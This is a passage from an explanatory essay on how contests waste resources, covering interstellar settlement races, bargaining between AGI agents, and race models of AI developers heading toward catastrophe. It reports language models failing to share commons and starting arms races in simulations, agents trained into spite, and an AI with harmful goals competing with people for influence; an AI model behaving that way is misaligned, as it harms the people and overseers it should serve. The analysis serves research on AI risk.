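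The mass of one solar system is minute compared with the prize of settling every reachable star. By Sandberg's figures, that mass could send more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards each of the 10²² stars within reach, at 96% of the speed of light. In earlier work with Stuart Armstrong, he found that a small fraction of a solar system was enough to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy, where they could build more probes to settle the individual stars. Two groups that burned a whole solar system in such a race would lose one part in 10²² of the prize, and with budgets that small they could not use up the rest, however fiercely they competed.

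Winners might spend each prize on the race for the next one. Suppose two groups have 1 unit each and compete for a prize of 10, then a prize of 100, with each prize divided in proportion to their spending. Each group spends everything it has in the first race, because spending another unit would win it more than one unit of the prize. Each then has 5, spends it all in the second race, and finishes with 50. Together they have spent 12 of the 112 units available, or 11%, even though each spent everything it had twice. If the prizes stay the same size, repeated contests waste a much larger share.

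How much settlers would waste therefore depends partly on how many hops they make. Hanson describes many generations of colonists hopping between stars, while Sandberg describes a few long journeys that cover most of the distance. Sandberg does find that stopping to collect fuel can get a group to its target sooner. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. A poorer rival, which would have taken 361 years to fly there directly, gathers resources nearby first and arrives after 214. But even at extreme speeds, fuel would use up only a small share of the resources within reach. To raise γ from 2 to 100 million, a civilisation would have to harvest a region with a radius only 464 times as large, or at most about 100 million solar systems, which is one part in 10¹⁴ of the stars it could reach.

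The race may also be one-sided. If both groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send an equally heavy probe to every target and get there first, so the weaker group has little to gain from racing. Sandberg thinks this changes when dust and radiation limit speed and both groups can reach that limit. Each extra probe then adds another chance of winning, and rivals could in principle spend any amount on them. He assumes that a group can hold whatever it has settled, because it could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss, and on that assumption rivals can contest each star only once.

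Selection also favours wasteful settlers only if thrift slows settlers down. A group that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can race as hard as everyone else and start using its resources once there is nothing left to race for. Its probes would need to carry extra instructions, but if these slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact, and the expansion of the universe limits how far settlers can go, which leaves selection less time to work. But the plan requires patience over billions of years, and settlers have to resist spending everything on defence when rivals catch up.

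Heavy losses are still possible early on. Sandberg warns that groups can no longer enforce rules on each other once they are far apart, so bad rules at the start could cause major waste. He cites an argument that resources will be worth up to 10³⁰ times more in the distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation. Groups that use up their resources now for fear of losing them could waste nearly everything, even if they spend very little on the race.

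### Copying a rival's strategy

The patient settlers are copying their wasteful rivals. *The strategy-stealing assumption* examines this kind of copying more generally. Suppose an AI system with harmful goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people can copy whatever the system does to gain influence, then by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. Jessica Taylor had made this argument for games in which the players' rewards add up to a fixed total.

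Contests waste resources, so the total left for the rivals is not fixed. If both sides waste the same proportion, their shares stay the same and each has less. But one side may be able to make a threat that the other cannot. Suppose A values its own victory at 100 and B's at 60, while B values only its own victory, also at 100. If they fight, there is a 40% chance that they destroy the prize, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning. A expects 30% × 100 + 30% × 60 = 48 from fighting and 60 from stepping aside, so it steps aside. B expects 30 from fighting and nothing from letting A win, so it would rather fight than let A win. The dissipation rate is zero, but A loses the whole prize because it cares more about avoiding destruction.

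### Whether AI agents would settle

Fearon's explanations for war also apply to AI agents. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton asks which of these causes of conflict very capable agents could overcome. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Software has some options that countries lack. For example, two agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have the copies report only what the agents need to know to reach a deal.

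In the earlier example, a fight would destroy a quarter of the pool of 360. B knows it would win 70% of the time and refuses an even split, but A suspects a bluff. If A's copy can confirm the 70% without revealing how B's weapons work, A can offer 220 and keep 140. Both then get more than they would expect from a fight, which is 189 for B and 81 for A.

Agents could also make promises that are hard to break. Clifton describes a "value handshake", in which rivals jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Agents that run on the same model may also reason that they will make the same choice. If two copies compete in a plain lottery for 100 and each is sure that the other will spend the same amount as it does, each expects 50 minus its own spending, so each does best by spending nothing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss this kind of reasoning in *Multi-Agent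 Risks from Advanced AI*. Some decision theorists accept it and others reject it.

These abilities would prevent fights but not necessarily arming. If the agents divide the pool according to the strength their copies find, each still has a reason to build up strength before the inspection. To avoid spending resources on arms too, they have to reach a deal before they arm.

Clifton also gives several reasons why agents might fail to settle. They might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. An agent that could make itself more transparent might not have time to do so while its rivals are growing stronger. Some civilisations might be so complex that the only way to learn how hard they would fight is to run resource-intensive simulations of them.

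More credible promises can also cause conflict. Suppose two agents can divide 100 evenly, but each can first bind itself to accept nothing less than 60. If only one does so, it gets 60 and the other settles for 40. If both do, they fight and lose everything. An agent that binds itself gains 10 if the other is flexible and loses 40 if the other is also bound, so binding is worthwhile when the chance that the other is bound is below 20%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each binds itself 20% of the time, so they clash in 4% of cases and lose 4% of the prize on average. If both believe the chance is below 20%, both bind themselves and a clash is certain. Clifton suggests that agents could agree on a further round of bargaining for cases where their first demands conflict.

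Some agents may not see conflict as a loss. Training that rewards an agent for beating others, rather than for its own results, could make it spiteful. In a simple lottery contest, two agents that care only about how far ahead they finish will together spend the full value of the prize instead of half.

Hammond and colleagues argue that progress in AI may not solve bargaining problems by default, since even very capable agents hide information when it benefits them. They describe most of the proposed methods for making agents transparent and trustworthy as still theoretical. In one experiment they cite, groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, and even the most advanced models avoided collapse only 54% of the time. In another, models in charge of eight imaginary nations started arms races from neutral conditions. Those models date from 2024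 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. But they do show that a model can learn the theory of cooperation in training and still fail to cooperate.

The argument that AI agents can settle conflicts using few resources seems strongest for mature agents that can read each other's code and deal with each other for a long time. It is much weaker for the first powerful agents, which may have to decide how much to arm before tools for reading each other's code exist.

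### Contests between AI developers

The companies that build AI are also in a contest, but the table is a poor guide to its cost. Much of their spending produces better products, and the same spending may create a danger that none of them can avoid.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop. More advanced technology earns more, especially for the leader, but each advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm keeps going as long as its profits grow faster, in percentage terms, than the risk of disaster.

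In their main example, the profits available to a firm grow at a rate β as its technology advances, and γ measures how strongly a lead raises its share of the market. (This γ is unrelated to the one for space probes.) Write λ for the risk of disaster per unit of time. When the firms are level, another step is worthwhile if

β + γ/2 > λ

β is the growth a firm would want even without a rival, and γ/2 is what it gains by taking customers from the other. In one example, β is 0.3, γ is 1, and λ starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If market shares did not depend on technology, both firms would stop at time 1.0, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. When they do, the leader stops between 1.9 and 3.5, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. The values are illustrative, but in this example competing for market share turns a moderate risk into a large one.

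The firms stop by 3.5 because each can see immediately when the other stops, and would then stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is also an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news helps, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first, as in a war of attrition. A firm that seriously doubts its rival's rationality may keep racing even when both would prefer to stop.

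Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Under a version of Hirshleifer's difference rule, a developer's chance of winning the market depends on how many months ahead of its rivals it finishes, so nobody's chance improves if all three finish a month earlier.

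In Gan's main scenario, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into this research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%. They would then finish in 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6% because safety research would have more time to catch up.

To see what drives the race, consider a developer deciding whether to take one more month. It will do so only if the delay reduces the total hazard, added up over the whole period, by at least

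N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead matters, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, it is 0.25%. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and the other 7.5 come from the contest.

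How much of the risk comes from the contest depends on which change Gan makes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the common rule's 6%. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. In a version where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

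Gan assumed the 50% research share and then chose the value of κ that would produce it, so these percentages are not evidence that competition drives real developers. The contest had to account for whatever part of that share discounting and shared danger did not. The 75% also comes from another group's worked example. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ can produce the assumed share.

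If everything the three developers have at stake in Gan's figures is worth 100, the prize makes up 50 of it. After allowing for catastrophe and delay, the developers can expect to keep 24 if they race and 79 if they follow the common rule. Racing therefore reduces their expected total by 55, which is more than the prize is worth. This could not happen in equilibrium in an ordinary contest, because a rival that expected to lose more than it could win would quit. It can happen here because a developer that quits still faces the danger its rivals create.

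For the same reason, restraint by one developer achieves little. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's level, the others slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57% instead of 6%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan calculates that if every developer raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. The race would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. But developers would be tempted to keep some findings private, and any delay in publishing would restore part of the contest.
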